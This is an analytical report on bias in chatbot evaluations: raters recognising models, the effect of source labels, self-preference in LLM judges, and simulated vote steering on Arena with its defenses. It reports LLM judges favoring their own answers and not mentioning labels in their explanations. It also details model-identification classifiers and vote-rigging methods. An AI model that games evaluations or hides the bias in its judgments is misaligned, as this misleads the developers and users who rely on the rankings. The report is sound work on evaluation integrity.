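A popular website from August 2025 shows how hard it is to infer recognition from votes. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users complained that the new model was cold and robotic. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous developer then built a page that showed pairs of unlabeled answers, one from each model. Visitors picked the answer they preferred in each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds, then learned which model they had favored. The developer had told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which".

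Among people who posted their results on social media, a slight majority preferred GPT-5 and a substantial minority preferred GPT-4o. They don't represent users in general, because they chose to take the test and publish their results during a public quarrel about the two models. Their votes also don't show whether they recognized either model. Someone who identified GPT-4o in all 20 rounds and voted for it out of loyalty would get the same result as someone who simply liked its warmer tone. The site could have distinguished these cases by asking people to guess the model after each vote.

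The developer's remark is still useful because the developer knew both models well and had compared many of their answers side by side. It suggests that such a person would have recognized the models by their formatting and length. Removing these cues might not have hidden the difference in warmth, which was what people were complaining about.

### How closely raters pay attention

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty paid participants, recruited through Prolific, read pairs of AI responses, picked the better one in each pair, and explained their choice on a new page that showed the chosen response again. In four trials per person, 200 in total, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading saying that the participant had selected it.

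Participants detected only 9% of the swaps. Eleven people made all 18 detections, and the other 39 missed all four of their swaps. Many then defended the response they had rejected. One participant had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". This effect, which psychologists call choice blindness, casts doubt on the written justifications that some labeling projects collect, since people can give sincere reasons for a choice they never made. Recognizing the model may therefore have influenced an annotator's choice even if the justification never mentions it.

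Raters may still recognize house style despite this result. The experiment tested whether people remember which of two responses they chose once the pair has disappeared from view. Raters can recognize a model while the text is still on the screen, and the headings or the first sentence may be enough. The response pairs also came from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released before ChatGPT existed, so they contained little of the house style that people know from today's chatbots. Careless raters could even rely more on a familiar look, because it is easier to notice than a factual error, but the experiment did not test this.

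The participants also noticed more than they reported at the time. Altogether, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who hadn't objected to any of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. Some may have assumed the page was right or not wanted to complain. Raters who suspect they recognize a model could stay silent for similar reasons unless asked.

### Why the rate should differ between groups of raters

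Crowd workers who do short online tasks are the group least likely to recognize a model, if they still resemble the ordinary participants in most detection studies. They may not, because some evidently use chatbots for writing, the experience that set Russell and colleagues' experts apart. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined survey answers from Prolific and a similar marketplace, MTurk. Human raters suspected that AI had written 17.9% of the responses in the main conditions, and most of these also triggered the researchers' other checks. However, workers learn less from pasting in an answer than from editing one.

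How often expert annotators recognize a model probably depends on their field. A doctor who checks medical facts may know no more about chatbots' prose than the clinicians who read the urology abstracts. A professional editor who revises AI drafts all day is much more likely to recognize a model's style. Full-time annotators also read many responses, but if their employer never tells them which model wrote each one, they can learn to tell the styles apart without learning which model each style belongs to.

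Leaderboard enthusiasts have the best chance of recognizing a model. They are likely to use several chatbots, they choose their own prompts, and on Arena they can question both models further before voting. They also see the models' names after each vote. Russell and colleagues' experts did well without any feedback, and the team expects that feedback would make such readers even better. The effect on the rankings depends on how many votes come from these enthusiasts. *Are LMARENA.ai Scores Skewed by Industry Insiders?*, which describes a game that tests whether people can identify models by their responses, suggests that ordinary users have less reason to visit Arena now that powerful chatbots are free elsewhere. Insiders would then make up a larger share of voters, but this is conjecture. Chen and colleagues describe Arena's voters as a large and changing public, which would include many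 people with little practice.

Even a skilled enthusiast would often misidentify models on a leaderboard with many of them. Suppose a voter recognizes 90% of Claude's responses and mistakes 10% of other models' responses for Claude's. If Claude writes one response in ten, then out of every 100 responses the voter correctly attributes 9 to Claude and wrongly attributes another 9 to it, so half of the voter's attributions to Claude are wrong.

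A modest recognition rate could still affect a close ranking. Suppose two models are equally good, and voters recognize one of them in 20% of their battles, the bottom of the range that the Carnegie Mellon researchers' own attempts imply. If one in ten of those voters picks it only because of who made it, and all other votes split evenly, recognition decides 2% of the votes. That is worth about seven rating points, as in the earlier example.

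However, recognizing a model may not change a rater's verdict. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), many participants could tell chatbots' answers from therapists', but this ability did not significantly predict how they rated the answers.

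## What raters do when they know or believe they know the source

Researchers can test how beliefs about the source affect a rater's verdict by telling raters who wrote each response, sometimes falsely. In most such experiments, people rate a text more favorably when they believe a person wrote it, and the effect can be even stronger when AI models act as judges. It is much less clear how people react to the names of rival chatbots.

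### Changing the label and nothing else

A source label is a statement, true or false, of who or what wrote a response. In the basic experiment, researchers show the same pair of responses to three randomly chosen groups of raters. One group sees no source labels, one sees true labels and one sees the labels swapped. Only the labels differ between groups, so if the groups' choices differ by more than chance would explain, the labels are responsible.

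In the example of the two invented models' answers about boiled eggs, suppose 50% of raters prefer Alder's answer without labels, 56% with true labels and 44% with swapped labels. Alder's name then adds six percentage points to the preference for whichever answer carries it. The difference between true and swapped labels is twelve points, because swapping moves the name from one answer to the other. Some studies report the smaller figure and some the larger, so their main results aren't always comparable.

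Swapped labels are useful because raters who see no labels may still have beliefs about the source. If many of them recognize Alder by its style, true labels add little information, and comparing the unlabeled group with the truly labeled one understates the effect of belief. A false label can give raters a belief that the text doesn't support, although raters who know Alder well may not believe the label.

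### Texts labeled "human" and "AI"

Most experiments on people compare human writing with AI writing. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgments from MTurk workers, who compared human texts with versions by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 in three tasks: making a Wikipedia introduction more readable, summarizing a news article and arguing for a position. The labels read "Human Generated" and "AI Generated".

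Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used *Exercises in Style* by the French writer Raymond Queneau, which retells one trivial story in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of these retellings and asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style, such as Cockney or a sonnet.

In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025), 846 people chose between human and AI answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. About half saw true labels and the rest saw none. The table gives the share of choices that went to the human answer.

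| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: readability | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues: summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues: persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Haverals and Martin: literary style | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% |
| Parshakov and colleagues: answers | 29% | 33% | not tested |

The label "human" helped a text in every case, but by very different amounts. Percentage points exaggerate the contrast a little, since votes are harder to shift when most raters already prefer one side. The Bradley–Terry scale allows for this. If labels move a text's share of the choices from p to p′, they are worth

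173.7 × [ ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) − ln(p / (1 − p)) ] rating points

By this measure, true labels helped the human texts by about 114 points in the readability task, 52 in the literary one and 29 in the question-answering one. The effect therefore does differ in size between tasks, though the cause is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues accepted workers with approval rates only just above 80% and paid them 42 to 60 cents a task, so some may have used the label as a shortcut. Readers also judge different things in literary passages and factual answers, which may contribute to the differences.

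Parshakov and colleagues found a smaller shift than their abstract suggests. AI answers won 67% of the labeled comparisons, down from 71%, though the abstract describes the preference for them as diminishing "significantly" once people know the source. The team also calculated its margins of error by grouping participants by gender instead of grouping each person's answers together, which makes the reported significance levels unreliable.

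Some people don't react to such labels. Participants in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) rated ChatGPT's texts as no less competent or trustworthy than human ones, even when they knew the source. In Zhang and Gosline's *How Do People Regard AI-Created Content?* (2023), raters compared work by professional writers, by AI, and by each editing the other's work. According to Parshakov and colleagues' summary, related work by the same pair showed that ratings rose when people learned that a human expert was the author, but hardly changed when they learned that AI was involved.

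In preference labeling, both responses usually come from AI, so a bonus for human authorship would go to neither, and lower trust in AI would hurt both about equally. A rater would favor one response because of its source only if she trusted one AI more than another, which can't be tested with only the labels "human" and "AI".

These experiments show that a belief about authorship can change people's judgments of identical text, but they don't estimate how much ratings would differ between the labels "Claude" and "Gemini". In the readability task, the difference between true and swapped labels was 30 points for ChatGPT's texts, 34 for Claude's and 35 for Llama's, but the workers never saw those names. Haverals and Martin named GPT-4 in their labels but contrasted it with a famous author. They found a similar bias with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but tested those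 only on AI judges. Parshakov and colleagues used four AI models about equally and did not report the effect of labels for each one.

Raters can also form beliefs about the source without a label. Zhu and colleagues asked the unlabeled group to guess which text a human wrote before choosing the better one. The guesses were right 50%, 57% and 50% of the time in the three tasks. Some combinations of guess and preference were more common than others, but the paper doesn't report which. Even a clear link between the two would be hard to interpret, since a rater may decide that a human wrote a text because she likes it. Labels avoid this problem because the researchers assign them.

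### Models with better and worse reputations

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question of model names in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They recruited 162 people through Prolific and gave each one a chatbot running one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5) or one of three generations of Anthropic's Claude. Before starting, each participant saw a landing page introducing a model from the same company, which was not always the model they were about to use. The page listed that model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity.

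A third of the participants used the model they had read about, a third used a weaker model than the page described, and the rest used a stronger one. The researchers asked participants for their impressions before and after three tasks: recreating a target image, writing to a prospective employer, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

| Impression before use | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
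|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations on usefulness, a small-to-moderate effect, and by 0.66 on intelligence, a moderate one. The gaps were no smaller among people who used chatbots often. Nobody had seen any output yet, so the gaps reflect only what the pages had led people to expect.

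After using the model, undersold participants raised their ratings and oversold participants lowered theirs. The oversold group still had the better impression, even though its models were weaker on average because the strongest models could not be oversold. Morabito and colleagues don't report the size of the remaining difference between the groups or test whether it could be due to chance, so this finding is less certain than the one about first impressions.

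GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the model's true tier. Each step in the description, from undersold to matched to oversold, changed the scores by 0.14 standard deviations, which could not be distinguished from zero. The quality of people's work did not predict how their impressions changed. Whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had gained confidence in working with it were better predictors. GPT-5's scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters, but the human raters also agreed only modestly with one another.

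The descriptions affected how people worked, at least on the task with the initials. Participants whose description oversold the model sent more and shorter messages, often just asking for another attempt, while those whose description undersold it wrote longer messages that built on the model's ideas. In a long conversation, a rater's beliefs about a model can therefore affect its responses as well as her ratings.

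Morabito and colleagues show that a reputation can influence people's view of a chatbot before they use it, and probably for some time afterward. They also conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as the models themselves, which their experiment doesn't establish. Participants gave impressions of a single chatbot rather than pairwise labels, and they were told which model they were supposedly using, whereas Arena's voters compare two anonymous models. The landing pages also supplied scores as well as names, and they contrasted versions from one company rather than models from rival companies. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the reputations of particular models.

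In the earlier paper *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested AI judges using models' real names and aliases such as "System Star". They left this test out of their experiments on people, assuming that people were "not likely to be impacted by the anonymity of model names".

Their own results make that assumption doubtful. In another test, they added a false note that 85% of people preferred one of the two responses, and showed each pair twice, switching which response the note favored. Human raters followed the note both times in 47% of pairs, compared with 25% for random choice. Even an irrelevant remark, such as that one system likes apples and oranges, had this effect in 35% of pairs. People who respond to an invented poll might well respond to a familiar name, although a poll is a more direct hint about which answer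 to choose.

None of these human experiments shows raters the same two chatbot responses with the models' names hidden, with the true names, and with the names swapped. That comparison would be decisive, and it would not be expensive. Suppose Alder's response wins 55% of the time with true names and 45% with swapped ones. With about 390 independent judgments in each of those two groups, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 51% and 49% would take about 9,800 judgments per group.

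### How LLM judges react to names

Developers often replace human raters with LLM judges, which are language models that compare or score responses. Researchers have tested how model names affect these judges in more detail than how they affect people, but the results can't replace results from people. When Haverals and Martin ran the same literary experiment on both, the difference between true and swapped labels was 13.7 points for people and 34.3 points for 13 LLM judges.

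The largest reported effects of model names come from a small study, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote short blog posts for the same ten titles. All three then judged the 30 posts without model names, with the true names and with two sets of false names.

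Posts generally did better under the name "Claude" and worse under "Gemini". Claude chose its own posts as the best 60% of the time when they carried its name, but 18% of the time when they carried Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without names and 11% with true names. Across the study, false names changed votes by up to 50 percentage points but changed ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12. This gap is to be expected when posts are close in quality, because a small change in a rating can change which post wins. Preference labels are also choices, so knowing the source may affect them more than it affects scores.

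When Claude favors a post labeled "Claude", it may be favoring what it takes to be its own work or responding to the name's good reputation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these effects by using labels that named no model. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated the sets on a seven-point scale. A set came with the label "your own selection" or one attributing it to "another language model", and either label could be false.

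The label "your own" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label. All ten judges scored sets higher under it, and whether the label was true made no significant difference. In most cases, the judges scored work higher when it was labeled as their own, and lower when it was labeled as someone else's, than when it had no label. The effect was less uniform when the team repeated the experiment with research proposals. The label "your own" raised their overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered their feasibility scores.

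LLM judges can therefore favor responses they believe are their own, even when reputation plays no part. Human raters don't have this bias when they compare chatbots, because they wrote neither response. Someone who uses one chatbot every day may feel some loyalty to it, but that is a guess, which the experiment on LLM judges doesn't test.

Hiding names doesn't remove every preference that LLM judges have for their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practicing doctors, and then had each model rank all eight answers. For every answer, the team calculated

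self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means a model placed its own answer higher than the others did. Since the answer is the same in both terms, a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes good answers. With names hidden, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own almost three positions higher.

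The researchers then revealed the names for 200 of the questions, which reduced self-preference on those questions only slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Nearly all of the bias must therefore come from something in the answers. The judges may prefer their own style, or they may rank answers by the same idea of good medical advice that they used to write their own. The study can't separate these explanations, and the researchers have not finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions.

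Chae and colleagues found no such preference in their unlabeled test after adjusting for the quality of each set and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges also found none. The results are compatible because the story ingredients were ready-made sentences, so the judges had no prose of their own to prefer. Together, the results suggest that labels bias LLM judges and that the judges separately prefer their own kind of answer, even without labels.

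Either bias would be hard to find by reading a judge's explanations. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), LLM judges most favored responses labeled as written by an expert, followed by those labeled as written by a human, an LLM, and an unknown author, but they almost never mentioned the label when explaining their verdicts.

### From recognition to ratings

If voters on an anonymous leaderboard are right whenever they think they recognize a model, the effect of its reputation on its win rate is

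overall shift = recognition rate × shift among the votes where recognition occurs

Suppose voters recognize Alder in 20% of its battles, and recognition raises its win rate in those battles by 10 percentage points. Its overall win rate rises by 0.20 × 10 = 2 percentage points. If Alder and its opponents are equally good, it wins 52% of the time instead of 50%, which raises its rating by 400 × log₁₀(0.52 / 0.48), or about 14 rating points.

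Both inputs are illustrative. The 20% is the low end of the rough estimate from the Carnegie Mellon researchers' attempts to tell two models apart. The 10 points is between the shifts of about 4 and 16 points that accurate human and AI labels produced in the experiments above. Model names could shift ratings by less or more. The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions.

| Recognition rate | 4-point shift | 10-point shift | 16-point shift |
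|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 rating point | 3 rating points | 6 rating points |
| 20% | 6 rating points | 14 rating points | 22 rating points |
| 40% | 11 rating points | 28 rating points | 45 rating points |

A company's reputation may raise the scores of all its models by about the same amount. If so, it would not change the seven-point gap between the two Gemini models at the top of Arena's November ranking, but it could change the order of models from different companies.

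Voters' mistakes change the result. Let h be the share of battles in which voters attribute Alder's response to Alder, and f the share in which they attribute the opponent's response to Alder. If the belief is worth d points either way, Alder's overall shift is

(h − f) × d

With h at 20%, f at 5% and d at 10 points, Alder gains 1.5 points, or about 10 rating points instead of 14. If f is also 20%, the gains and losses cancel and Alder's rating doesn't change, though many individual labels are still wrong. If voters mistake other models for Alder more often than they recognize Alder, its good reputation lowers its rating.

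A similar calculation applies to a model that resembles Alder, as Kimi K3 resembles Claude. Suppose a third model, Cedar, learned from Alder's outputs, and voters attribute 15% of Cedar's responses and 5% of Birch's to Alder. Against Birch, Cedar gains (15% − 5%) × 10 = 1 percentage point, or about 7 rating points, from Alder's reputation.

The simple product also assumes that voters who recognize a model react to it as strongly as everyone else would. Leaderboard enthusiasts may recognize models more often and have stronger opinions about them. Suppose half the votes come from enthusiasts, who recognize Alder 40% of the time and then favor it by 15 percentage points, while the other voters never recognize it but would favor it by 5 points if they did. The averages are still 20% and 10 points, which multiply to 2 points, but the overall shift is 0.5 × 0.40 × 15 = 3 points, or about 21 rating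 points. If the enthusiasts instead split evenly between admirers and equally strong critics of Alder, the average shift is zero.

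## Deliberate vote steering on anonymous leaderboards

Voters may favor a model they recognize without meaning to, but vote steering is deliberate. In simulations based on real Arena votes, researchers changed models' ranks with about a hundred to a few thousand steered votes. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a case on a live leaderboard.

### Identifying the target

A company that wants to promote its own model may not need to study the model's style to recognize it on Arena. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, written with members of the Arena team, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that the company could log every response its model sends out and check the responses it sees on Arena against that log. The company could also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words.

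Fans, gamblers and rival companies have to identify a model from the text of its responses. To test how well this works, the team collected 50 responses from each of 22 models to every question in a large set. For each question and target model, they trained a simple word-counting classifier to decide whether a response came from the target. On ordinary English questions, the classifiers were right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models whose results the team reports in detail. On the most revealing questions, accuracy passed 95% for most models.

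These scores are higher than those of some classifiers that handle any question, partly because the task is easier. The attacker picks the question in advance, already has sample answers to it, and needs only a yes or a no.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested a method suited to a model's own developer. Their program checks how closely a response follows the probabilities the target model assigns to each successive word. It identified 91% to 100% of the responses from three small open models, but also flagged 10% to 13% of other models' responses.

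A classifier trained on one question is of little use for another, so a leaderboard could try to protect itself by rejecting repeated questions. But in *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) built a detector that works on questions it has never seen. They first trained a small model to imitate the target, then blended it with its untrained version to control how closely its responses resembled the target's. They trained the detector to score the target's real responses above the imitations, and the imitations above responses from other models. In a second round, they used closer imitations, which were harder to distinguish from the real responses.

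Each test paired a response from the target with one from another model. The table shows how often each method picked the target's response on questions from Arena.

| Target | Word counts | Standard neural classifier | InterPol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.1% | 88.3% | 94.6% |

Cho and Kim report a 32% average improvement in accuracy, but the baseline is the average of six methods, two of which look only at length. Their detector's lead over an ordinary neural classifier is smaller on Arena's questions than on a standard set of instructions. The main lesson for leaderboards is that new questions do not restore anonymity. Even when the detector saw only the responses, its accuracy stayed between 88% and 99%.

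### What 100 steered votes are worth

Suppose the invented model Alder has won half of 3,000 honest votes against opponents of its own strength, and someone adds 100 steered wins. Alder now has 1,600 wins in 3,100 battles, or 51.6%, and its rating rises by

400 × log₁₀(1,600 / 1,500) ≈ 11 points

That would more than close the seven-point gap between the top two models in Arena's November ranking. A model's score is harder to move when it has many honest votes. Alder would need about 62 steered votes to gain seven points if it has 3,000 honest ones, but about 620 if it has 30,000.

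Detector errors reduce the effect. If the detector mistakes the opponent for Alder, the attacker votes for the opponent and Alder takes a loss. If it reports Alder in a battle between two other models, the vote has little effect on Alder. The table shows what happens to the same 100 votes.

| Where the 100 votes go | Alder's win rate | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to Alder | 51.6% | 11 points |
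| 95 to Alder, 5 to its opponents | 51.5% | 10 points |
| 75 to Alder, 25 to its opponents | 50.8% | 6 points |
| 65 to Alder, 35 to its opponents | 50.5% | 3 points |
| 13 to Alder, 87 in battles without Alder | 50.2% | 1.5 points |

A loyal fan who guesses the model from its answers might come close to the accuracy in the fourth row, which is about how accurately the Carnegie Mellon researchers told two models apart. A fan who voted only when sure would do better.

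Even an accurate detector can produce the result in the last row. If a leaderboard draws pairs at random from 129 models, Alder appears in 2 of every 129 battles, or about 1.6%. Over 10,000 battles, a detector that catches 95% of Alder's responses finds it about 147 times. If the detector also wrongly flags 5% of other models' responses, it falsely flags about 960 battles, so only 13% of the flagged battles include Alder. The attacker can require more certainty before voting, but will then miss more of Alder's appearances.

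Cho and Kim's accuracy figures do not settle how serious this problem is, because the target was present in every one of their tests.

### How many votes change a rank

Huang and colleagues ran their simulation on 1.67 million real votes from 477,322 Arena users, covering 129 models. The simulated attacker saw random pairs of models, voted for the target when they recognized it, and otherwise abstained. The team assumed 95% detection accuracy and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles.

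| Target | Change in rank | Steered votes | Battles the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The abstract's figure of roughly a thousand votes is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The number needed depends on the gap to the next model and on how many votes the target already has. LLaMA-13B had 2,443 votes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47,703, which helps explain why LLaMA-13B was so much easier to move.

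The simulation may make the attack look easier than it is, because its vote totals seem to leave out false alarms. In most cases, steered votes make up about 1.6% of battles, the share in which one of 129 models should appear. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of other responses would prompt votes in nearly another 10% of battles. The simulation does account for missed targets, since lowering the detector's accuracy from 100% to 90% raised the number of battles needed for the 50-place climb from 80,000 to 100,000.

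Zhao and colleagues compared vote steering with careless voting, using a smaller public set of 55,000 votes on 64 models. They assumed that a given share of the votes came either from people who chose at random or from someone who always chose the target model. The table shows the resulting ranks of two target models.

| Target and type of vote | Original rank | 1% of votes | 5% of votes | 10% of votes |
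|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, random | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, steered | 21 | 23 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, random | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, steered | 36 | 34 | 34 | 29 |

Steering the votes also raised the rank of a third model, Llama-2-13b-chat, although the paper's ranks and stated gains for that model don't agree. Shifts of one or two places may be noise in such a small dataset, since Llama-2-7b-chat dropped two places when 1% of the votes were steered in its favor. At 10%, steering clearly raised every target's rank, whereas random votes lowered one model, raised another and left the third unchanged.

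Ten percent is a large share for an attacker to supply on an established model, but it is more plausible for a new one, which has few votes and may appear more often while the site collects them. When Zhao and colleagues sent 100 questions to the live site in October 2024, two models that came out two days later wrote 20% of the responses. At that rate, each appeared in about one battle in five, so an attacker targeting one of them could have found it 100 times in about 500 battles. Finding an average model in a pool of 129 that often would have taken about 6,500 battles.

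### Votes in battles without the target

Waiting for one model to appear is slow. By January 2025, Arena had more than 190 models, so each took part in only about 1% of battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker's votes in the other 99% can also change the target model's ranking, because the Bradley–Terry model fits all the ratings together.

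Suppose Alder and Birch have never met, but each has fought 1,000 battles against a third model, Cedar. Alder won 500 of its battles and Birch won 520. The fit puts Alder level with Cedar, and puts Birch above both of them by

400 × log₁₀(520 / 480) ≈ 14 points

Now someone casts 50 votes for Cedar in battles between Cedar and Birch. Cedar leads that series 530 to 520, so Birch drops to about 3 points below Cedar. Alder's record against Cedar hasn't changed, so the two remain level. Alder therefore ranks above Birch, even though it was in none of the new battles.

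Only the differences between ratings matter, so we could also say that Cedar gained 17 points and raised Alder's rating with it. If Alder and Birch had also been compared with each other many times, those results would reduce the effect of the same 50 votes.

To exploit this link, an attacker has to identify both models in every battle. Min and colleagues trained a neural classifier on 25 models, and it correctly identified the model behind 79% of responses to new questions. It was also right about 328 of 360 responses that they obtained through Arena from three of the models. In the simulations, the attacker then cast whichever vote would most help the target.

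The table shows how many places a target gained from 20,000 new votes when the attacker steered only the target's battles or all battles. The first row is an average over several targets.

| Conditions | Target's battles only | All battles |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows every model's name | about 4 | about 10 |
| Attacker can't identify the models in half of the battles | 0 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Target never appears in the new battles | no gain | 5 to 6 |

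These tests used far more than the "hundreds of new votes" mentioned in the abstract. The advantage was smaller under more realistic conditions. In a simulation with 25 models, an attacker who knew only the public ratings and used the imperfect classifier raised four targets by about 2.6 places on average. Steering only the targets' own battles gained 1.8 places, even with unrealistically perfect recognition. Access to the full voting record made a much bigger difference, with gains of about five places.

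Cho and Kim tested a simpler version of the idea on about 140,000 Arena battles released in July 2025. Their attacker voted for the target and against the three models that initially led the ranking. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first took 22,200 battles, compared with 45,800 when the attacker voted only for o3. Reaching second place took 2,000 battles instead of 16,800.

Better detection reduced the number of battles needed by much less, about 19% on average. A program that only counted the words in each response got o3 to first place in 22,200 battles, the same number as InterPol. But Llama 4 Scout, which started in 45th place, needed 64,700 battles with InterPol and 99,300 with the word counter. In these simulations, an attacker therefore gained more from choosing which battles to vote in than from identifying models more accurately. Cho and Kim caution that their figures are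 useful for comparing methods, but not for estimating what an attack on the live site would require.

### Making steering more expensive

Huang and colleagues told Arena's developers about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on defenses. The site already had Cloudflare's bot protection, limits on how often people could vote, and a check for voters with unusual patterns. It also discarded votes when a response named its model. During the collaboration, the developers began adding a login and Google's reCAPTCHA, which tries to tell people from bots.

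The team judged each defense by what it would do to the attacker's bill:

total cost = (N / m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the detector

N is the number of actions the attack requires, and m is the number each account can perform before the site blocks it. Without defenses, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing, so the detector is the main expense. The team estimated the detector's cost at no more than $440, the price of collecting responses from 30 models to 200 questions.

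Requiring a login raises the cost per account, especially if each account needs its own phone number. A rate limit lowers the number of battles per account, so the attacker must buy more accounts. In the simulation, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 206,000 battles. If accounts cost 50 cents each (an invented price) and each can be used for 100 battles, the attacker needs 2,060 accounts and pays $1,030. A limit of 10 battles raises this to 20,600 accounts and $10,300. Users in the dataset cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so a fairly strict limit would probably inconvenience few people. An attacker can wait out a daily limit, but honest votes keep accumulating in the meantime.

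If every battle required a new question, attackers could avoid most of the added expense by using a detector that works on unseen questions, such as those of Min and colleagues or Cho and Kim. The requirement had looked like the most expensive obstacle because Huang and colleagues estimated that an attacker would spend about $2.20 on training data for each question, which comes to more than $450,000 for 206,000 battles. Their estimate assumes a separate classifier for each question.

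Sites can also look for suspicious voters. Huang and colleagues' test calculates how probable a user's votes would be if the user behaved like past voters, and flags anyone whose votes fall among the least probable 1%. In a simplified example, suppose Alder usually wins 20% of its battles. The probability of voting for it three times in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the test flags anyone who does. If Alder usually won half its battles, every sequence of three votes would be equally probable, and the test could not single any out. This kind of test is therefore weakest for closely matched models, where a few votes matter most.

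The 1% threshold could also mistakenly flag up to about 4,800 honest users if it were applied to all 477,322 users in the dataset.

An attacker can evade the test by voting with the public ranking in battles that don't matter to the attack. Huang and colleagues proposed publishing slightly altered ratings, so that an attacker who follows them will vote differently from ordinary voters. Larger alterations caught more attackers in their simulation but made the published ranking less accurate.

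Min and colleagues tested other defenses and found that none stopped steering completely. When an attacker always abstained if the target model was absent, suspending users who gave the same answer 100 times in a row removed 80% of the target's gain. The probability test caught an attacker who steered every battle, but when that attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, detection fell to 20% and the target kept more than 85% of its gain.

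They also tried discarding votes for any model whose chance of winning, based on existing ratings, was below 30%. An attacker who steered every battle could still raise the target six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. The rule would also discard honest votes for the expected loser, which would exaggerate the gaps between models.

In the one test on the live Arena site, on October 13, 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a script to submit 100 questions and votes, and got past both of the site's bot protections, Cloudflare and reCAPTCHA. They voted for a tie every time to avoid distorting the ranking. The test shows that automated votes could get past these protections at that time, but not that a large campaign would have escaped notice or that the votes survived later filtering.

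Arena may have changed its defenses since then. According to its policy statement, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have an equal chance of appearing in a battle, with adjustments to protect the leaderboard's integrity. Changing how often models appear can slow an attacker who waits for one target model to appear, but it does less against someone who steers every battle. Huang and colleagues concede that no defense would stop a rich attacker, who could hire many people to vote.

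### Evidence from live leaderboards

All the rank changes in these studies were simulated. In early 2025, Arena stated in a note in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard, but it could only have known about attempts it detected. No confirmed case of fans or companies steering Arena's votes appears to have become public since then. One anonymous person claimed online to have used a script to steer votes and to have made thousands of dollars betting on the ranking. Arena replied that a script would not be enough to beat its defenses, but no public evidence shows whether the votes counted.

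Companies can also improve their rank without steering votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes private testing on Arena, which lets a company try several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. This works even when every voter is honest, so defenses against malicious voters would not prevent it.

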